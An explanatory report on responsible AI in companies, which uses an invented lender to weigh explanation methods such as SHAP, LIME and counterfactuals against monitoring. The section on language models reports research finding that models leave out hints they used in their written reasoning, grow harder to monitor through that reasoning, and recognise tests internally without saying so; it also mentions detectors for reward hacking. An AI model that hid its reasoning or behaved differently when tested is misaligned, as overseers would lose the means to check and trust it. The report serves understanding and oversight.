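# Corporate AI responsibility: dividing effort between explainability and monitoring of deployed models

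## The two kinds of work and the teams that do them

Corporate AI responsibility is the work a company does to keep the AI systems it builds or buys lawful, fair, reliable and open to challenge. Companies often call it "responsible AI". Part of the work is explaining to customers, staff and regulators how a model (a program that has learned from past data to turn inputs into an estimate, a ranking or text) reached a particular result. Another part is watching, auditing and governing models once they are in use. Both need specialists, who are scarce. A manager with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on explanation and how much on monitoring and governance.

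*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work, most of them based on interviews. The tasks these studies describe most often are fairness testing (checking whether a system treats demographic groups differently), designing explanations, and documentation. Documentation now continues after release, and some teams keep internal databases of the failures that users report. In studies from before about 2023, individual advocates improvised much of this work. More recent studies describe people employed to do it, including engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts.

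Explanation and monitoring compete for the same few people. A data scientist who can work out which inputs pushed a loan application towards refusal can also build the check that compares this month's applicants with last year's, but can't do both at once. Deng and colleagues report that companies tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to core model development first, and that responsibility staff often work within deadlines and budgets that product teams set.

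Money is also short. Participants in workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025 listed the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring qualified people among the obstacles, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports that seven of eight workshop participants at one start-up agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources. The sample is small, but they agreed even though they had just finished a session that brought out where governance and product goals coincide.

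The two kinds of work also cost money at different times. Much of the spending on explanation comes early, when developers choose a type of model and build the software that produces explanations. Each later request for an explanation adds a smaller cost. Monitoring costs money every month that a model runs.

### An invented lender

An invented consumer lender, with invented numbers, illustrates the choice. It has ten responsibility staff and four AI systems. Its credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default. The model scores 10,000 applications a month, and the lender accepts 6,000 of them. About 5% of the accepted loans default, or 300 from each month's lending, and the lender learns which ones 12 months after making the loan. A second model flags suspected fraud. The personnel department has bought a third system, which screens job applicants' CVs. The fourth is a chatbot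 that answers customers' questions. It runs on a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word.

| System (invented lender) | Origin | Output | When the lender learns the true result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | Built in-house | Estimated risk of default | After 12 months for accepted loans; never for refused applicants |
| Fraud model | Built in-house | A flag on a suspicious case | After about a month |
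| CV-screening tool | Bought in | A ranking of job applicants | Slowly for people it hires; never for people it turns away |
| Chatbot | Built on a language model | Free text | Often there is no single right answer to compare with |

By the time the lender can count all the defaults among the loans it made in one January, it will have made another 72,000 loans with the credit model's help. The lender gets no repayment record from the 4,000 applicants it refuses each month, and any of them may want to know why they were refused.

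### What the words mean

Explainability is the ability to give people an understandable account of why a system produced a given output. Interpretability is the narrower technical study of how a model's inputs and inner workings produce its outputs. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on bank and insurance regulation, makes nearly the same distinction, with explainability dealing with why a model recommended accepting a credit application and interpretability with how it reached that recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025) also treats explainability as the broader idea.

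Usage varies, though. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reverses the two terms, with explainability as the "how" and interpretability as the "why". Business writers use "explainability" much more broadly. Brown's *Why companies need artificial intelligence explainability* cites a definition from MIT researchers of explainability as the ability to manage AI projects so that models are "value-generating, compliant, representative, and reliable". A company that adopted this definition would count much of its monitoring as explainability spending, and could no longer tell how it divides its money between the two.

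Some models are interpretable from the start. A small decision tree is a chain of if-then rules, and a loan officer can follow an application down the branches to the result. No one can do that with a large neural network, whose output depends on thousands or billions of learned numbers acting together, so staff have to explain its output afterwards, from outside the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that every interpretable model is explainable, but not vice versa. They add that explainability comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on who is asking.

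Explanations of single decisions usually take one of two forms. A feature attribution scores each input by how much it moved a particular output. For a refused applicant, existing debt might have raised the estimated risk more than anything else on the form. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling someone that their mortgage would have been approved had their average debt been 15% lower. Either form can be clear and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed.

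Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system while it is in real use. Rao and colleagues sort it into six kinds:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays up and consistent
- human factors: whether its output is of high quality and people can see what it is doing
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and directives
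- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

The human-factors category overlaps with explanation, so no company's accounts will separate the two perfectly.

Much monitoring is meant to detect drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the invented lender advertises to students, its applicants get younger, and the inputs have drifted. If rents rise sharply, people with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers may default more often, and the relation has drifted even though the application forms look the same. The lender needs outcome labels to detect this second change directly. These are the actual results it later compares with its predictions. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repaid.

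In validation, people other than the developers critically check that a model works for its intended use. Banks often combine this with monitoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, lists ongoing monitoring as one component of validation, alongside a review of the model's design and a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes. The two terms are still worth distinguishing, because validation ends in a judgement about whether a model is fit for its purpose, usually before first use and again after a significant change, while monitoring supplies measurements between those judgements.

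An audit is a periodic examination of a system or its controls against stated criteria, by someone who did not build it. The Federal Reserve expects internal auditors to judge whether the company's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, but does not expect them to repeat a validator's tests. At the invented lender, a validator would run the credit model on past loans that the developers never used. The monitoring team would compare this month's applications with the ones the model was trained on. An auditor would ask to see the validator's results and would check whether anyone acted on the monitoring team's last alert.

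Governance is the set of rules, roles and records that determine who may deploy, change or stop a model. How much governance a model needs depends on its materiality, meaning the size of its effects and the importance of its purpose. The credit model is highly material on both counts. Governance also covers overrides, in which a person goes against a model's recommendation, as when a loan officer approves an applicant the model scored as too risky. It must also account for the difference between a provider, the company that builds an AI system, and a deployer, the company that uses it. The lender is only the deployer of its CV-screening tool.

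### One model from design to retirement

Work on the credit model begins before anyone writes code. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk framework that the agency is now revising, a company first studies the setting in which a system will work and then makes an initial decision whether to go ahead. The lender knows it will refuse thousands of people a month, and if it wants to give them explanations it can trust, it may prefer a simpler model to a slightly more accurate one. The monitoring team needs to set a starting level of accuracy and decide how large a drop should trigger a review. For governance, the lender enters the model in its inventory and names an owner, because naming one during an incident would be much harder.

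Validators review the model before release. NIST asks for assessors who were not front-line developers of the system, and the Federal Reserve adds that a reviewer needs expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. At this stage, explanation methods serve the company more than its customers. Where a model is too complex for anyone to check its theory, the Federal Reserve accepts that interpretability measures may be the more practical test. A validator who finds that an applicant's postcode drives many refusals can ask what the postcode stands in for before the model is used on real applicants. The validator also tests whether the model's predictions are accurate for loans that were not used to develop it. Someone must then sign off on the model, and the same policy should specify who can refuse to do so.

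Deployment starts with a pilot and checks that the model is compatible with the lender's older systems. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* includes both tasks. Applicants begin to receive reasons for refusal, and loan officers see reasons next to the scores and decide when to override the model. The monitoring team sees live data for the first time and can immediately check whether real applicants resemble the people in the historical records, though it can't yet tell whether they will repay.

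The three questions are easiest to tell apart once the model is in routine operation. A refused applicant who asks "Why did it decide this?" wants an answer about one case. "Does it still work?" is a question about thousands of cases together. No single explanation can settle it, because a faithful account of a refusal shows what the model computed, not whether such applicants would have repaid. A system can also pass every performance check while the company loses the ability to explain its decisions, a build-up that *TRACE* (2026) calls "explainability debt". This could happen at the lender if engineers updated the credit model but forgot the separate software that writes the refusal letters.

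*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that an alert is of limited use if engineers cannot determine what changed, why, how serious it is and what to do next. Finding out often requires explanation methods, and NIST lists easier debugging and monitoring among the benefits of explainable systems. But a diagnosis leads to action only if a named person has the authority to limit the model, send it back for redevelopment or switch it off. A replacement model must then go through validation, and the explanations for its outputs need new tests too.

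Retirement is a separate stage, and NIST asks companies to have procedures for phasing systems out safely. For the credit model, the work continues after the last decision. A customer may challenge an old refusal, and the lender can explain that refusal only if it has kept the records and the version of the model that produced it. The lender also will not have labels for the final month's loans until a year after it has switched the model off.

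The bought-in CV-screening tool and the chatbot go through the same life cycle, but the lender cannot see all of it. A provider may treat its code, data or methods as proprietary, so the lender has to validate the CV-screening tool largely by testing its outputs. The chatbot can give different answers to the same question because a language model picks each word partly at random. The Federal Reserve's guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images), so the lender has to work out for itself which controls suit the chatbot.

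Ten people cannot do all of this thoroughly for four systems. With one more month of a data scientist's time, the hypothetical lender could test whether the reasons it gives refused applicants match what the credit model computed. It could instead use the month to look for a warning sign that appears in less than a year, or to read chatbot transcripts. To choose, it needs to know how much an extra month would achieve in each kind of work. Deciding whether explanation matters more than monitoring would not help, because the lender already does some of both and will have to continue.

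## How explanations are computed and when they are wrong

The credit model produces only an estimated risk, so the reasons in a refusal letter come from separate explanation software, which works backwards from that estimate to the applicant's details. There are several methods for doing this, and they may give different reasons for the same refusal. The most widely used methods do not guarantee that an applicant who acts on the stated reason will get a better score. The lender has to know what its software computes before it has a data scientist spend a month testing the reasons.

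### Dividing credit among the inputs

SHAP, the best-known method of feature attribution, uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The rule divides a team's winnings fairly when some members win more together than they would separately. In a credit model, the inputs are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's estimated risk and the average estimate.

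Suppose the invented lender refuses an applicant whose estimated risk is 0.30, against an average of 0.10 for all applicants. For simplicity, suppose the model has only two inputs, existing debt and payment history. The software keeps the applicant's debt, substitutes the payment histories of many other applicants one at a time, and averages the model's risk estimates. This gives 0.18, the estimated risk when only debt is known. Doing the same with the applicant's payment history and other applicants' debts gives 0.14.

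Debt alone therefore adds 0.08 to the average risk, and payment history alone adds 0.04. These add up to 0.12, but the applicant's risk is 0.20 above average. The remaining 0.08 appears only when heavy debt and missed payments occur together, so the software needs a rule for dividing it between the two factors.

Shapley's rule is the only way of dividing credit that meets four requirements. The credits must add up to the whole rise. An input that never changes the output gets no credit, and inputs with identical contributions get identical credit. If a problem splits into parts, an input's credit for the whole must equal the sum of its credits for the parts. The applicant's rise splits into three parts. Debt gets all of the 0.08 that it adds alone, and payment history gets all of the 0.04 that it adds alone. The joint 0.08 depends equally on both, so each gets half. Debt ends up with 0.12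 and payment history with 0.08, which sum to 0.20.

An equivalent calculation reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes.

| Order (invented applicant) | Change when debt becomes known | Change when payment history becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 |
| Payment history first | 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
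| Average | 0.12 | 0.08 |

For a model with p inputs, the Shapley value of input j is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

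Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of credits, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. Their result concerns the fair division of credit, and a credit does not predict what would happen if the applicant changed. For example, replacing this applicant's debt with other people's debts lowers the risk from 0.30 to 0.14 on average, a fall of 0.16, but the Shapley value of debt is 0.12. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), which uses SHAP to explain a program for predicting disruptions in fusion reactors, warns against treating credits as such predictions.

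The number of averages the formula requires doubles with each added input, from four for two inputs to 1,048,576 for 20. An older brute-force approach even retrained the model for every subset of inputs, according to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). SHAP avoids retraining by filling in unknown inputs from other people's records. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, also tries only a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted linear equation whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that this approximation assumes independent inputs and a linear model, and real credit data rarely satisfy either assumption. Tree SHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, uses their branching structure to reduce computation.

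In one set of experiments, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used Kernel SHAP with 500 sampled subsets and 100 background records, which takes up to 50,000 model runs per explanation. With those settings, explaining the lender's 4,000 refusals a month would take up to 200 million runs. Ordinary hardware can handle that for a small credit model, but the computing would be expensive for a large neural network. The lender is more likely to run short of people who can choose suitable background records and check the results than of computing power.

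### Local approximations and counterfactuals

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one application, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The coefficients show how steeply the estimated risk rises or falls with each input near this applicant, without a comparison to the average applicant.

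Whoever runs LIME must choose how far the copies may differ from the original. If they stay very close, the formula is of little use for judging changes large enough to matter to a borrower, but a straight line may not fit copies that vary widely. Decision trees cause a particular problem because their output changes in steps. When every copy falls on the same step, LIME assigns zero importance to every input.

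The software produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change that would alter the decision. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 0.20. The software holds fixed what the applicant cannot change, such as age, and varies the rest. It might find that the estimate would fall to 0.19 if the applicant owed a third less. Staff can check this by running the altered application through the model once, so counterfactuals are the easiest kind of explanation to verify.

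The check covers only the model and that exact change. An applicant who pays off debt from savings has altered two inputs, and the second change may cancel the benefit of the first. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time the applicant returns. Usually, more than one change would work. A year without missed payments might also have brought the risk below 0.20, and the software's definition of "smallest" determines which change the applicant is told about.

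### Models simple enough to read

A company can avoid much of this work by choosing a readable model, such as a small decision tree or a scorecard that adds points for each missed payment. The calculation itself would then explain a refusal, so no one would have to test whether a separate explanation was faithful to the model.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) argues that companies should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes whenever a decision has serious consequences. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues that explaining such models perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, partly because an explanation that matched a complicated model in every case would have to be as complicated as the model. A simpler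 explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the company will not know which ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that the field developed on low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, whereas even one error could be too many in a high-stakes decision.

People disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP on the premise that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three or four rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used. More generally, many different models often fit tabular data about equally well, and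 a readable one may be among them. Bilodeau and colleagues' conjecture that neural networks trained on tables can turn out quite simple gives this some indirect support. If they are right, a readable model could replace such networks with little loss of accuracy.

The argument does not extend easily to the lender's chatbot, because no existing scorecard can answer customers' questions in fluent English. Readable models also become harder to understand as they grow, and a decision tree with 500 branches is no easier to follow than a neural network. For the credit model, though, the lender can train both kinds and compare them on past loans. If the readable model raised defaults from 5% to 5.2% of accepted loans, there would be 12 more defaults among each month's 6,000 loans. The lender could weigh the losses from these defaults against the salaries of the people who would otherwise build and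 test explanations. Comparing the models on past loans would not show whether loan officers make better decisions with a readable one.

### Why attributions go wrong

Two correct attribution programs can give different scores because they measure different things. Suppose a model estimates the same high risk across a wide range of debts. For an applicant in the middle of that range, LIME gives debt a score near zero, while SHAP gives it a large score because the average applicant owes far less. Integrated Gradients, a method common with neural networks, adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference case to the applicant and may give a third score. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a published example in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ and no one can tell which is right.

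The choice of comparison group matters as much. The refused applicant's Shapley values came from a comparison with all applicants. The lender could equally well compare the person with accepted applicants, whose average risk is 0.05. Most accepted applicants have good payment histories, so the risk with only debt known might be 0.08, and the risk with only payment history known might be 0.13. The Shapley values would then be 0.10 for debt and 0.15 for payment history. The main reason for refusal has changed from debt to payment history, although the model and the application are the same. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, the performance of Integrated Gradients also varied with the reference case, and there was no way to tell in advance which one suited the task.

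Correlated inputs cause errors in explanations that a better comparison group will not fix. A boosted-tree model, a common choice for credit scoring, consists of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the first tree picks one of them more or less by chance and captures most of what they share, so later trees gain little from the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) calculated in *The Attribution Impossibility* that the chosen input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, this formula gives one of two equally useful inputs about 2.8 times the credit of the other. They added a correction factor to make the formula fit their measurements.

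Retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse the importance ranking of its inputs. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their lending example has two inputs, income and the ratio of debt to income, with a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank each input first about half the time.

They also proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can match the model, stay the same after retraining and order every input without ties. Of two equally good models, one can rely more on the first of two correlated inputs and the other more on the second. A ranking without ties that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them. The proof-checking program Lean has verified this result.

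A refusal letter based on such a ranking can still be correct. If the retrained model does rely more on income, income is the right reason to give for its decision. But the letter doesn't show that income matters more than debt in general, because an equally accurate model trained on the same records would have relied more on debt. The theorem also concerns rankings across all applicants, so it applies less directly to a letter to one person. It is a more serious problem for the validator checking whether postcode drives refusals, since the answer may depend on the random seed.

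Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 versions of the model, averaging their attributions and reporting ties where the inputs are interchangeable. By their calculation, this reduces reversals to under 1%. However, the average describes all of these versions, and the lender used only one of them to refuse the applicant. Readable models also have this problem. The lasso, a linear model that drops weak inputs, may keep one of two correlated inputs and discard the other, and a different sample of loans could reverse the choice.

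A dishonest developer can exploit the fact that LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model on artificial applications, many of which combine details that no real person has. The developer could add a component that recognises these applications and passes them to a harmless second model. The explanation would then describe the harmless model, while real applicants got their scores from one that used sex or ethnicity. *IDP-PGFE* also warns that someone can use SHAP to produce misleading interpretations that hide bias. The invented lender has more reason to worry about this with its CV-screening tool, which it didn't build, than with its own credit model. It can protect itself by testing the tool on real CVs, changing one detail at a time, and ignoring any explanations from the provider.

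### What the impossibility theorem proves

Even a stable, honestly produced attribution may not reveal what an applicant wants to know. An applicant who learns that debt raised their risk will probably infer that owing less would lower it. In a 2024 journal paper, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference can be no better than a guess for a large group of methods and models.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method gives credits that add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output, as 0.12 and 0.08 add up to 0.20. When a model adds together a separate effect for each input, a linear method gives each input credit that depends only on that input's own effect.

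A model with one input shows why this is a problem. Suppose debt is the only input, the applicant's risk is 0.30 and the average is 0.10. Completeness forces the attribution for debt to be 0.20, whatever the model does at other levels of debt. The risk might rise steadily with debt, or it might peak just below this applicant's debt and already be falling. Slightly more debt would raise the risk in the first case and lower it in the second, but the attribution is the same. The general proof similarly shows that changing a model's output for inputs far from the applicant's can produce any attribution without changing the model's behaviour nearby.

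Formally, the theorem limits any test that uses only attributions to distinguish two kinds of model, such as those in which more debt raises the risk and those in which it lowers it. The test's worst-case chance of recognising the first kind plus its worst-case chance of recognising the second cannot exceed one, which is the sum that tossing a coin achieves.

The proof assumes that the input varies continuously around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes people outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to bend in different directions in different places. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The usual methods give the right answer for linear models, which do not meet it.

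The theorem covers only the worst case, so attributions might still work for the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, including one of credit approvals. They raised or lowered one input at a time by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the direction of change little better than chance in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data but failed on the images. The tabular networks were small and no boosted trees were tested, so the results give a lender that uses such trees reason for caution but don't show how well attributions work on its model.

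Bilodeau and colleagues propose simply running the model with the change in question. To establish the right answer in their own tests, they used 20 altered copies of a case for each input. For a credit model with ten inputs, checking all 4,000 monthly refusals this way would take 800,000 runs, compared with 200 million for Kernel SHAP at the settings above. The lender could then tell applicants which changes would help. It would not learn how much each input contributed to a refusal, but few applicants ask for that.

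Later work has extended the theorem more than it has challenged it. Caraker and colleagues added stability under retraining, which Bilodeau and colleagues do not consider. They wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. They also cite a 2024 proof by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can misrank binary inputs, which the theorem does not cover because it assumes continuous inputs.

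Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show a response to photographs of people, because the researchers had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. The lender could run a simple version of this check by training a copy of the credit model on shuffled repayment records, so that there was nothing to learn, and showing staff the SHAP results for both models. If staff found both equally convincing, they would know not to rely on plausibility.

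### Explanations from language models

Almost none of this applies directly to the lender's chatbot. A credit application has a few dozen inputs with clear meanings, but a conversation has thousands of words whose meanings depend on one another. Developers instead rely on the text the model writes or on measurements of its internal workings.

A written rationale is the text that a chatbot produces when a customer asks why it gave an answer. The model generates it like any other text, and nothing ensures that it describes how the model produced the earlier answer. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. It is a better candidate for an explanation because the model computes the answer from both the question and the reasoning, but it may still omit whatever determined the answer. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes between reading text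 and producing it, and analyzing them does not depend on what the model writes about itself.

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by removing or changing it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests from earlier work: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or filler, the written reasoning probably did not produce it. It is also a bad sign if the answer changes when the reasoning is only reworded.

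Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours one answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often acknowledged a hint in only 1% to 20% of the cases where they used it. It also reports a 2026 evaluation of 12 models with published weights, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

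Differences between tests probably account for part of this spread. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that do not reason at length, but it used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. A faithfulness percentage applies only to the model, task and kind of hint tested, so the lender can't apply a figure from exam questions to conversations about late payments.

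The lender also cannot take accuracy as a sign of faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports a 2026 finding that rewarding a model only for correct final answers, a common training method, reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points and left accuracy unchanged. A chatbot could therefore pass every accuracy test after an update even though its stated reasoning had become less trustworthy.

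*Position* (2026) describes a test that a company can use without access to a model's internals. The tester changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the stated reason implies. If the chatbot tells a customer that it can't move a payment date because the account is overdue, the tester would repeat the conversation with an account that is up to date. If the chatbot still refused, the stated reason was not the real one, or at least not the only one. Since the chatbot's answers vary by chance, the tester would have to run each version several times. *Position* also proposes training models to pass this kind of test, which might make their explanations more faithful.

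### What laboratories expect of interpretability

The laboratories that build the most capable models expect written reasoning to become less informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) presents an OpenAI team's work on two warning signs, a model's ability to solve problems without writing anything down and its ability to control what its reasoning contains. Better basic training and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase the second. The team calls both signs imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade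 as AI develops.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from pursuing a full understanding of how neural networks work to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team wants to inspect activations directly and to investigate the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which researchers can measure progress.

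*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into sentences. It trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from that description alone. Both copies receive more reward the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents this as an advance on earlier tools, whose complex output experts still had to interpret.

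Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the activations indicated that the model had identified a conversation as a test, although its written text did not mention this. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentator's account of the research, gives the rate as 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. If a model can tell tests from real use, good results before release are weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

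The descriptions need checking because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Two programs that learn together could settle on wording that helps one of them rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. Their evidence supports using the tool to find leads for an investigation, but it is much weaker support for treating a single description as the reason for an answer.

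Some researchers are more optimistic about fully understanding networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. In the last layer of one early image model, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons (the network's basic units). After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, they could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with trillions of parameters, but presents the overall view as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not yet explain why a chatbot gave one customer a particular answer, because the answer depends on how many neurons act together.

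Few companies that use AI can apply these tools themselves. Reading activations requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally does not get. The lender could get them by running a model with published weights on its own machines, but would then need a specialist to interpret the results. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors that read activations to catch models cheating on their tasks, which is closer to monitoring than to explaining answers to customers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a test that needs only ordinary access to a rented model. It checks whether an answer depends on each written step and whether a step is enough to produce the answer. Because the lender has four systems to cover, it would probably do better to start by changing the facts in a few hundred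 chatbot conversations and recording how often the answers change in the way the stated reasons imply.

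## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

The lender shows its loan officers reasons next to each score because it expects the reasons to improve their decisions. Even a faithful explanation may not help, since an officer may misread it, ignore it or trust it too much. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving some people an AI system's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. In several of these experiments, explanations made people follow the advice more often without making their decisions more accurate.

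### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly contests for start-ups with a social purpose. Its staff screen out about half of the entries before outside judges read the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which 228 people did this screening for 48 proposals, chosen at random from 531 entries to a 2024 contest on health equity. Of the screeners, 72 were experts (MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 were community screeners, most of them business undergraduates.

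Each person worked under two of three conditions. The first offered no AI help. The second showed whether GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, recommended passing or failing the proposal on each of five criteria. The third added a written rationale of about 200 words for each recommendation. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes per proposal.

| Result | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
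|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that people passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with GPT-4, all proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement where GPT-4 recommended a pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement where GPT-4 recommended a fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

People with no AI help never saw GPT-4's recommendations, so the first column shows how often their decisions happened to match them. GPT-4 recommended passing 42% of the proposals. The researchers had set its pass mark to suit MIT Solve's aim of screening out more than half, so the lower pass rates in the other two columns don't by themselves show better judgement.

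The rationale had a clear extra effect only when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion. MIT Solve's staff regard three of the five criteria as objective, such as whether the start-up has at least a prototype, and two as subjective, including whether a proposal is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion, people followed it about equally often with and without a rationale. On a subjective criterion, the recommendation alone made people 20 percentage points more likely to fail the proposal, and adding the rationale raised this increase to 32 points. Without AI help, people had failed only 24% of these proposals. Overall, experts were about as susceptible as the students.

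The researchers' account of whether decisions improved changed from version to version. The early draft assesses decision quality only in a supplementary analysis, using outside judges' ratings. In that analysis, people who saw the recommendation alone picked better proposals than either of the other groups. But most of the draft is about how strongly rationales influence people, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary for executives, *The Future of Decision-Making*, described the AI that gave rationales as "particularly effective". A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covered 3,002 decisions. It reported that people with either kind of AI help did better than people working alone, and that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations.

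The latest version is less favourable to rationales. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), it concludes that recommendations alone improve decisions but recommendations with rationales do not, even though people comply with them more. Compliance increased most when the AI recommended rejection, which led people to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the same version, adds that the panel had four members and that rationales also reduced wrong acceptances. In every version, a rationale was no improvement on a bare recommendation, but the versions differ on whether people with a rationale still did better than people with no AI.

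The researchers attribute this to people reading the rationale instead of checking the proposal. They call rightly rejecting bad advice a "productive override", and Wright quotes their conclusion that narratives suppress such overrides. Mouse-tracking data in the draft gives this some support. Among people who saw a rationale for failing a proposal on objective grounds, those who clicked around more were more likely to pass it anyway. However, they may have clicked more because they already doubted the advice.

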